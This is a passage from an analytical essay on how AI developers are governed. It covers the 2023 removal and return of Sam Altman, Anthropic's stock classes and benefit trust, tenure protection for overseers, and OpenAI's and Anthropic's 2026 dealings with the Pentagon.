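In his testimony, Altman addressed the general charge of dishonesty more than the particular ones. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," as KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. When Molo then put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't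 aware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). Witnesses often respond this way under cross-examination, and it doesn't imply guilt, but these answers did little to settle the particular claims.

Murati, whose evidence about the DSB damaged Altman, testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she described her criticism of him as "completely management related". Someone can consistently believe that a chief executive sometimes deceives his colleagues and that dismissing him would be worse. Her support for Altman might make her a more believable witness, since she would have had no wish to supply grounds for his removal. But Sutskever testified, according to Reuters,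 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", so it is hard to be sure what she wanted before the board acted.

The fullest reply came from two directors who joined after the dismissal, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. They commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews, including with Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, and examined more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman. WilmerHale found that the board's decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact.

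That finding is about why the directors acted, and it is mostly consistent with Toner's sworn account of their reasons. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. The finding does not settle whether Altman told the board that a committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one. Still, Taylor and Summers did not accept the former directors' version of events, and they had access to far more documents than outsiders have. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

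### Which of these were bypass

The table applies the three conditions of bypass to the nonprofit board, except for the India test, which lacked the DSB's approval.

| Matter | Within remit? | Uninformed in time? | Costly or impossible to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Unclear | Yes, on sworn evidence | Not on the first day |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Probably | Misinformed, on a press account | Depends on when Toner found out |
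| India test | Yes, the DSB's | Approval missing | Yes, once people had used the model |
| Startup Fund | Yes | Yes, on Toner's unsworn account | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo review | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Toner's seat | Yes | Misled, but found out | No |

Only the India test probably meets all three conditions, and even there Microsoft made a decision that belonged to the DSB. The complaint against OpenAI's executives is that they did not make sure the board promptly learned that a partner had broken the rules. This is a serious reporting failure, because directors who don't know about a breach can't ask for better terms, but it is different from making a forbidden deal.

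ChatGPT is the hardest case to classify. The Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release, did not yet exist, and a board cannot be bypassed on a decision it has not reserved for itself. Someone who thinks a board with a safety mission automatically has a say over any major release would answer yes to the first question in the table, but would still have to explain why the directors, if they were so concerned, did not ask for ChatGPT to be withdrawn while that was still easy. The GPT-4 enhancements would count as bypass if OpenAI released the unapproved ones before Toner found out, but the published account does not make clear whether it did. The remaining three cases show poor reporting at most, although some of it may have been deliberate.

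Toner would probably object to judging the items one by one. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that Altman could always offer an innocuous-sounding explanation for each, and that after years of this the directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. Directors who learn about ChatGPT from social media can reasonably wonder what they would have missed had it been less popular. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, each omission is evidence that the board was also unlikely to know about other decisions, including some it could not have reversed. But people who have dismissed a chief executive will remember his omissions better than the many times he did inform them. Only the board's papers could show how many of those times there were.

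## Who can appoint and remove whom

In November 2023, a majority of OpenAI's directors no longer believed what Sam Altman told them, and they used their clear legal right to remove him as chief executive. Five days later he had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, so dismissing Altman required the votes of all four others: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. On 17 November 2023 they announced his dismissal, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before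 the public did. The directors could legally ignore Microsoft. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

Over the weekend Microsoft and venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return. The directors talked to him, but late on Sunday they instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

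On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs if they chose to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo joined Bret Taylor and Larry Summers on a new board. In concessions to the old directors, Altman accepted an outside review of the affair and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

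### What Microsoft's offer changed

No court or shareholder overruled the directors. Before Microsoft's offer, an engineer who disliked the dismissal could complain or look for another job alone. Many employees also held stock in OpenAI, which was then worth more than $80 billion according to Time, and they would have lost much of the stock's value if the company collapsed. The offer let them threaten a collapse while keeping their colleagues, their boss and a salary.

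A staff move to Microsoft would have defeated the purpose of dismissing Altman. The directors wanted OpenAI's technology under a leader they could oversee. At Microsoft, the same people would have gone on building it under Altman, and the nonprofit's board would have had no authority over any of them.

Suppose OpenAI's directors thought that replacing Altman would do the mission 30 units of good and that the disruption would do 10 units of harm, so they would dismiss him. If employees then threatened a walkout that would do a further 100 units of harm, the dismissal would be worth carrying through only if the chance of a walkout was below 20%. More than nine in ten employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, so a director could think that most of them were bluffing and still put the chance of a walkout above 20%.

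Nobody knows how many staff would have gone to Microsoft, because it never had to hire them. Such an offer is effective partly because, if it works, the staff stay where they are and it costs the outside party very little.

### Did the directors fail to explain themselves?

Many people blame the directors instead, because the directors accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty and gave his employees almost nothing to judge the accusation by. The employees' letter complained that the directors had never produced written evidence, although they had Sutskever's memo. Even Murati, the memo's main source, signed the letter. On this view, the same board with the same powers would have succeeded in removing him if it had published its reasons on the Friday and found a successor the staff trusted.

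There is a good deal in this, but it can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft and the venture capitalists had money at stake whatever Altman had said to his board. Taylor and Summers had the results of a long law-firm review and kept him. The former directors have since made their complaints in public and under oath, and by 2026 investors valued the company at about ten times what it was worth in 2023. (Investors who have watched that growth admittedly have more reason to forgive Altman than employees had on the first day.)

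The two explanations are also compatible. In the example, if explaining the dismissal well had cut the chance of a walkout from 50% to 15%, the dismissal would have been worth carrying through. Without Microsoft's offer, even a badly explained dismissal might have stood.

### OpenAI since the recapitalisation

Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, though it owns only about a quarter of the stock. Investors received ordinary shares in the October 2025 recapitalisation but still cannot vote on directors. If the board refused to dismiss a chief executive who ought to go, the Foundation could replace the directors with people who would.

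This second chance is less useful than it seems, because almost all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at the time of the recapitalisation. If the Foundation wanted to remove the company's directors, it would mostly be removing its own directors from that board. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors and no shareholder can remove them, which was largely true of the directors in 2023 as well.

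The arrangement may not last. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed said he would not be surprised if OpenAI had trouble going public at a reasonable valuation and asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement as a result.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

During that weekend in 2023, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to Time, he told all of them it could not. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for a planned Nasdaq listing makes it easier to judge whether he was right.

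The filing divides the company's stock into five classes, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
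| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of some directors |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Election and removal of Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial stake. A source quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of Anthropic. Without the Class F share, he and his colleagues would therefore have little say once the company was public.

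Founder LLC's members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the majority vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute that vote. *Anthropic IPO* also reports that Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board.

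Anthropic's public shareholders would decide a matter only if the founders couldn't reach a majority among themselves. In that case, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. The company acknowledges in its filing that the structure makes it harder to remove directors by a shareholder vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

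### The seventh seat

La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills three by itself, and the other shareholders, which in practice means the founders, fill another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Most summaries of the filing say more simply that the trust elects a majority of the board.

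According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus gives the trustees no power to dismiss Dario Amodei directly, so they would have to act through the directors. They can replace their own three directors with people who agree with them, but they need four of the seven votes. Three of the other directors owe their seats to the founders, and the trust can't replace the seventh without the nominating committee's approval. If the seventh seat is vacant, a three-to-three vote would leave him in office.

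The founders can't build a majority alone either, because they need the trust to nominate the seventh director. But a deadlock favors current management. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with management would have to go to the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the trust's choice of a fourth director.

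Something close to the three-against-three board has already existed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, left in May. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, then counted three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. He came to think that Anthropic had probably counted Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among the trust's appointees. If so, the trust's majority had depended on her.

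The trustees also have to know when to act. The design calls for five, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. By mid-2026 Kingston counted only three: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who works on national security; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. He thought the three covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI systems less well. Thezvi similarly describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds could probably recognise when a chief executive was misleading the board about money, but they would find it harder to tell if he was misleading it about a model.

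### How others can overrule the trust

Other people at Anthropic can also take away the trust's powers. Under the original rules, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), trustees could amend the trust with the agreement of the stockholders or, for a time, the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, which the article calls "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. By late 2025 it had reached 85% of the voting power under the certificate in force before the offering, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines. An alternative route required at least 75% of the founders' own voting stock.

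*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, cited the supermajority rule as a reason to doubt that the trust could ever defy investors. An 85% vote is normally hard to get, but investors who fear for their money might unite as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when more than 90% of them joined together within a few days.

The 2026 prospectus moves this power away from investors. Google and Amazon are to hold Class N stock, which has no general vote, and the old percentages need not carry over to the new classes. Thezvi concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so an early employee who pledged a large holding will have far more votes than a recent recruit.

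In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive defeated the board with the support of most of the staff. Anthropic's chief executive would need similar support to defy the trust, along with that of his fellow founders. But Anthropic's employees would only have to vote, while OpenAI's had to threaten to wreck the company by quitting. A vote is much less dangerous for the company, but it also makes the trust easier to defy, because nobody has to give up a job.

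Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. It does not specify how far in advance, whereas California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice from the OpenAI Foundation. The timing matters because the trustees' main response is to change directors, and finding three people willing to challenge the founders of a trillion-dollar company could easily take more than three weeks.

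Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears and the employees' Class E stock expires with it. The founders and employees would then lose the special votes that let them overrule the trust, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic. The board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, as KSL reports. When directors serve staggered terms, a hostile buyer usually has to win two annual elections to replace a majority. Companies adopted staggered terms to discourage takeovers, and many have since dropped them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. If the trust loses its Class T stock, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit provisions, but no independent body would choose most of the directors.

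Israel was right that Anthropic's chief executive is more secure in the job than Altman was, partly because no group of outsiders at Anthropic can remove the chief executive on its own, as four directors did at OpenAI. Whether that is a strength depends on whether the next chief executive an overseer wants to remove deserves to be removed.

### Companies that one person or a parent controls

Some other developers are controlled by one person. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't replace him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it went public, whereas Anthropic's plan at least requires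 Dario Amodei to persuade three other founders. A director of Meta or SpaceX who objects to a deal can argue or resign, but has no realistic way to dismiss the leader who made it. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, which can dismiss DeepMind's leaders at any time, a power that Anthropic's trust doesn't have over Anthropic's leaders. But Alphabet also sells DeepMind's models, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its votes.

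### Protecting overseers from removal

Governments have long protected some officials who must say no to powerful people by limiting the grounds for removing them. An American president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, but in 1935 the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. A developer could give similar protection to trustees or members of a safety committee, who would serve for a fixed period and lose their seats early only for proven misconduct.

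Such protection helps most against quiet pressure. With it, Toner's paper would hardly have threatened her seat, because publishing something unwelcome is rarely malfeasance. The chair of a safety committee could delay a release without worrying about who would vote on his seat the following year.

A rule against dismissing directors would not have kept the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in place. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had any legal power to remove those directors, who resigned because they thought staying would destroy the company.

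An independent agency is in a stronger position than a private overseer. If engineers leave one telecommunications company for another, the same commission regulates both. A private overseer has authority over only one company, so staff can escape it by changing employers, even if the overseer is protected from removal.

Investors can also withdraw their money, though some companies can afford to lose it. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the filing, so its directors could withstand many angry investors. But the company also has large spending commitments. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, puts its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel. A short pause would cost Anthropic little by comparison, but a year without new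 products could be ruinous. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

Protection therefore seems most useful for overseers with narrower powers than dismissing the chief executive. Seven hundred people may threaten to resign to save a leader they admire, but they are much less likely to do so when a committee delays a release by three weeks. OpenAI's committee chair testified that nobody had resisted the delays he asked for. A protected committee that can block individual releases may get its way more often than a board that can only dismiss the chief executive.

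Security of tenure also protects trustees who should go, because neglecting the papers or growing too fond of the founders rarely counts as misconduct. The protection also needs someone to enforce it. President Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 without alleging any of the permitted grounds, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. A private trustee in that position would have to sue one of the richest companies in the world. A single fixed term avoids some of these problems, because members have no reappointment to lose and bad members eventually leave without having to be removed.

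## Direct dealings with governments and the military

Even directors and trustees whose seats are secure can't stop a deal if they learn about it only after it is signed. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks about three days after talks began, which left its overseers little time. Unlike most customers, the Pentagon can also punish a company that won't sell on its terms, as it did to Anthropic the same week.

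### From the first call to the amendment

Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Anthropic had been the only large commercial developer with models approved for use at the Pentagon. In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on Friday the 27th to drop two restrictions on the military's use of the company's Claude models. One covered mass surveillance of Americans and the other fully autonomous weapons.

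Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, was meanwhile looking for alternatives. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump," he recalled, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised an investigation by the *New Yorker*. Hvylya dates the call to at least two days before the deadline. But according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Sam Altman started the talks, a day after Hegseth met Amodei. In both accounts, the talks had begun by about Wednesday the 25th.

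Altman told his staff about the talks in a memo on Thursday evening, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *OpenAI Sees Pentagon Deal Amid Anthropic Standoff* (2026). On Friday afternoon he told a staff meeting that a potential agreement was emerging, and a few hours later he announced it on X. By then President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth had called the company a supply-chain risk.

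Andrew Marantz, one of the *New Yorker* reporters, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract. Marantz's description seems fair for the first day or so, but less fair after the Thursday memo. Altman also urged the Pentagon not to give Anthropic the label, according to The New York Times.

Under the published part of the contract, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to particular laws and policies that the contract names. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) OpenAI relies on engineering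 as well as the contract. It will supply the models only through the cloud, not on drones or aircraft, and will run classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden requests.

Charles Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. He added that nobody can tell how firm the limits are without reading the whole contract (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). OpenAI says government rules bar it from publishing the rest of the contract. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the extra terms "window dressing".

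Many critics worried about personal data that agencies buy from brokers, such as the locations of people's phones. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said that weekend the company couldn't protect against an agency buying such data. Altman then asked Michael to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by Monday 2 March they had agreed on language that rules out deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data, but that nobody had formally signed it. Altman told employees the same day that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

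On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware at OpenAI, announced her resignation. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation, and called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to Reuters' *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon*. Altman had already admitted something similar. Kalinowski does not mention the board in the posts that Reuters quotes.

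OpenAI defended both the deal and its haste. It said that it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready, and that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. Altman said he had moved quickly to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the industry, but the government still formally applied the label to Anthropic in March. OpenAI's motives for wanting a deal soon were reasonable, but they don't explain why it announced the deal before settling the language on purchased data.

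### Whether the board or the SSC reviewed it

OpenAI's published account of the agreement doesn't mention the board or the Safety and Security Committee. No known public record shows whether either reviewed it before the announcement. The lack of a record isn't evidence either way, because companies rarely publish what their directors discuss, especially about classified work. Two or three days was long enough to arrange a call, and the chief executive, who told his staff on Thursday, may well have told his directors too.

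Even a complete record might not show whether the contract bypassed formal oversight, because it is unclear whose decision it was. The contract didn't need the OpenAI Foundation's consent. The SSC would review a release, but it is unclear whether putting an existing model into a classified network counts as one. An agreement about which military uses will be blocked by OpenAI's classifiers does seem to be a matter of "safety and security", and most people would probably expect the committee to see it.

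The terms were still easy to change for a few days. Altman reopened the clause on surveillance over a weekend, so a committee that had first learned of the deal from X could also have asked for changes. Hvylya reports that OpenAI lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems where Claude was running, and was relying on a $50 billion deal with Amazon, announced that Friday morning, to put its technology into Amazon's cloud. Its models therefore probably did not start classified work that weekend. Cancelling the whole agreement would have been much harder, since OpenAI had just seen how the government treated a developer that said no.

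OpenAI could clear up most of this by publishing the date the SSC first heard of the talks. Publishing that date would reveal nothing classified.

OpenAI leaders' contacts with the armed forces have since grown. The Pentagon said it would convene a working group of developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff, and OpenAI agreed to take part. In November 2026 the company hired Dan Driscoll, Army secretary until September, to advise on national security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). Driscoll and the working group will help OpenAI's executives understand what armies want, but they will help the SSC only if somebody reports back to it.

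### Anthropic's refusal and its two court cases

Anthropic did not object to military work as such. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* (Frenkel, Metz and Barnes) reports that Michael had been negotiating a $200 million contract with the company for weeks. On the last morning of the talks, Hegseth's team was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which had left loopholes in its earlier promises. The talks then stalled over the Pentagon's wish to analyse bulk data about American citizens, according to The Decoder, which draws on reports in The Atlantic and The New York Times.

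Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise that OpenAI and xAI accepted. OpenAI says its terms were better than those Anthropic had described. Outsiders cannot compare the two sets of terms without the full text of both.

A leader can bypass the board by refusing a deal as well as by agreeing to one. Turning the Pentagon down put Anthropic's federal business at risk, so its directors and trustees had as much reason to want a say as OpenAI's directors did. Amodei was carrying out their policy if he consulted them before he refused, but otherwise he may have committed them to a dispute with the government that they could not easily end.

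In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it forbid contractors to use Claude. It had previously used such powers against companies with ties to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei, according to *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

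In August a federal court in California found that the first designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking in public, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

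According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, the California ruling keeps the ban lifted for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* is more convincing because it explains that the ruling covers only one of two laws, so contractors must still obey restrictions under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

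On the appeals court's reading, a supplier is a risk if it might deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary, even without malice. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that the model had refused, though Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

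The court also relied on an episode in which an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The two accounts are consistent only if raising a concern is different from objecting, and a general who is told about the concern during an operation may not see much difference.

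OpenAI also trains its own models, updates them and runs classifiers that refuse some requests. It says it keeps full discretion over these safeguards. If the Pentagon came to dislike them, it could make much the same argument against OpenAI that it made against Anthropic. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. OpenAI's position is better than Anthropic's for now because the Pentagon agreed to its safeguards.

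### Who decides how an army uses a model

Many people think a company should not restrict an elected government's armed forces. Altman made this argument himself, and said he was surprised that so many of his critics trusted unelected technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters. Michael added that law and Pentagon policy already forbade the uses Anthropic was worried about. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said, according to SFist (2026).

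On the other side, a company that sets conditions on a sale isn't commanding the Pentagon, which can reject them and buy elsewhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract, or kept using Claude on unclassified systems, without blacklisting the company. Amodei also said that current technology could not safely and reliably carry out mass surveillance or power fully autonomous weapons. Manufacturers often limit their products for this reason. It is a good reason for limiting use in weapons, but a less persuasive one for surveillance, which AI models may already do rather well.

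A developer's conditions are harder to defend when the military has no other supplier. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and that he wanted every developer on the same terms because he needed redundancy. His concern was reasonable, since a government that relies on one supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier demands. The problem has become smaller since 1 May, when the Pentagon announced agreements with other leading AI companies for classified work (cited in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

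The two chief executives agreed about a good deal. Amodei accepted that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Altman told his staff that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions", as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reports. They disagreed about how far a company should insist on its own general limits before it sells anything.

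The supplier seems to have the stronger case on whether it may restrict how the government uses its model. If the government badly needs a model without restrictions, it can ask Congress for a law that compels companies to provide one, and legislators would have to vote for it in public. But the government's case grows much stronger once soldiers are relying on the model, since a company that switched it off during an operation because it disliked the target would be making a military decision.

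Neither argument settles who should decide inside the company. A president's authority over the army does not give a chief executive authority over his board, and OpenAI's directors could accept everything Altman said about democracy and still vote not to sell. If a supplier has the right to set terms, that right belongs to the company, and its board may want to exercise it rather than leave it to one person negotiating against a deadline.

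Congress also has civilian authority over the armed forces. Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth and Altman on 23 March with questions about the designation, the negotiations and the contract's safeguards. She asked for answers by 6 April, but a single senator can't compel anyone to answer.

### When the customer can punish a refusal

The supply-chain designation also affects what a developer's own overseers can do. Suppose a board thinks that a military contract is worth 10 units to the company and will do 30 units of harm. It counts accepting the contract as a net loss of 20 units, so it refuses. If refusing might bring a designation that does 50 units of damage, the board should refuse only when the chance of a designation is below 40%. The threat of designation can therefore change the board's decision even though the board keeps all its legal powers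 and nobody has hidden anything from it.

The threat may be greater after a contract is signed. An SSC that learned of a dangerous flaw might want OpenAI to suspend a model the Pentagon was using, or to add a classifier that blocked more requests. Either step would limit functions that the Pentagon might consider necessary. No court has decided whether a safety pause could justify a designation, but after the September ruling a cautious lawyer has reason to advise against pausing.

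A rich developer can resist government pressure more easily. Anthropic had ample cash and was preparing one of the largest stock offerings in history while its designation was in force. The directors of a smaller company that earned most of its money from government contractors would vote knowing that the company might not survive a designation.

A board can reduce the problem by settling its limits before talks begin. The chief executive then starts with conditions the directors have already approved, and the customer can decide whether to accept them before anyone depends on the product. The threat of punishment remains, as Anthropic's case shows, but the directors have chosen to take that risk.

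### Going to the president

Technical leaders sometimes take a matter to political leaders while a specialist office is still working on it, or instead of talking to that office. In the United States, the specialist office is usually part of the executive branch. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. It therefore seems odd to say that someone who has persuaded the president has bypassed such an office.

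The objection is often right. If CAISI's only job is to give advice, and the president hears the advice and rejects it, CAISI has done its job, even if a developer's chief executive argued for rejecting it in the Oval Office. Officials who lose such arguments may complain that the executive went over their heads, but the president is entitled to listen to the executive.

xAI's entry into classified systems may be a case of this kind. Hegseth's department gave its Grok model access despite concerns that several agencies had reportedly raised, including the National Security Agency, according to Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). If the report is correct, the agencies knew about the plan and had objected to it. Hegseth may have made a bad decision, but he overruled them rather than bypassing them,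 unless a law required one of them to agree first.

The White House also reportedly instructed the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts that other agencies can use, to add Grok to its supplier list. The agency therefore knew of the plan, but federal contracting officers have duties of their own, such as judging a supplier responsible before awarding it a contract. The instruction may only have sped up their work, but if they skipped that judgement because the instruction came from the White House, they neglected a duty that the president had no power to waive. The case counts as direct dealing by xAI's leaders only if one of them asked for the instruction.

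Political authority is the power to set policy and direct subordinates. A statutory duty is a task the law requires a particular office to perform, such as running a test, making a finding or giving notice. A president can tell an official what result he would like, and can often replace one who disagrees. But if the law requires an office to make a finding before the government acts, the president's approval cannot substitute for that finding.

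The Anthropic dispute shows the difference between presidential support and legal authority. Trump needed only a social media post to order agencies to stop using the company's products, but Hegseth needed a legal basis for the designations, and courts examined whether he had one. The California court struck down one designation. The Washington court upheld the other after reviewing Hegseth's findings, including that no other reasonable option was available. The president plainly supported both designations, so his support can't have decided the cases.

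Some overseers are also outside the president's chain of command. California's attorney general, for example, answers to the state's voters. If Altman agreed with a president to move OpenAI's headquarters to Texas, the OpenAI Foundation would still have to notify the attorney general before consenting to the move.

A president with full authority may still lack the information to use it well. If he hears about an AI model only from the company that sells it, he is in the same position as the uninformed overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model. A specialist office can correct this only if it reports to him before he commits himself. Bypassing the office may therefore weaken the president's real authority as well as the office's. Boeing's appeals to senior aviation regulators, which bypassed the regulators' own engineers, raise a similar problem.

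The White House accord of September 2026 is the broadest agreement so far between technical leaders and a president. Trump signed it on the 29th with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

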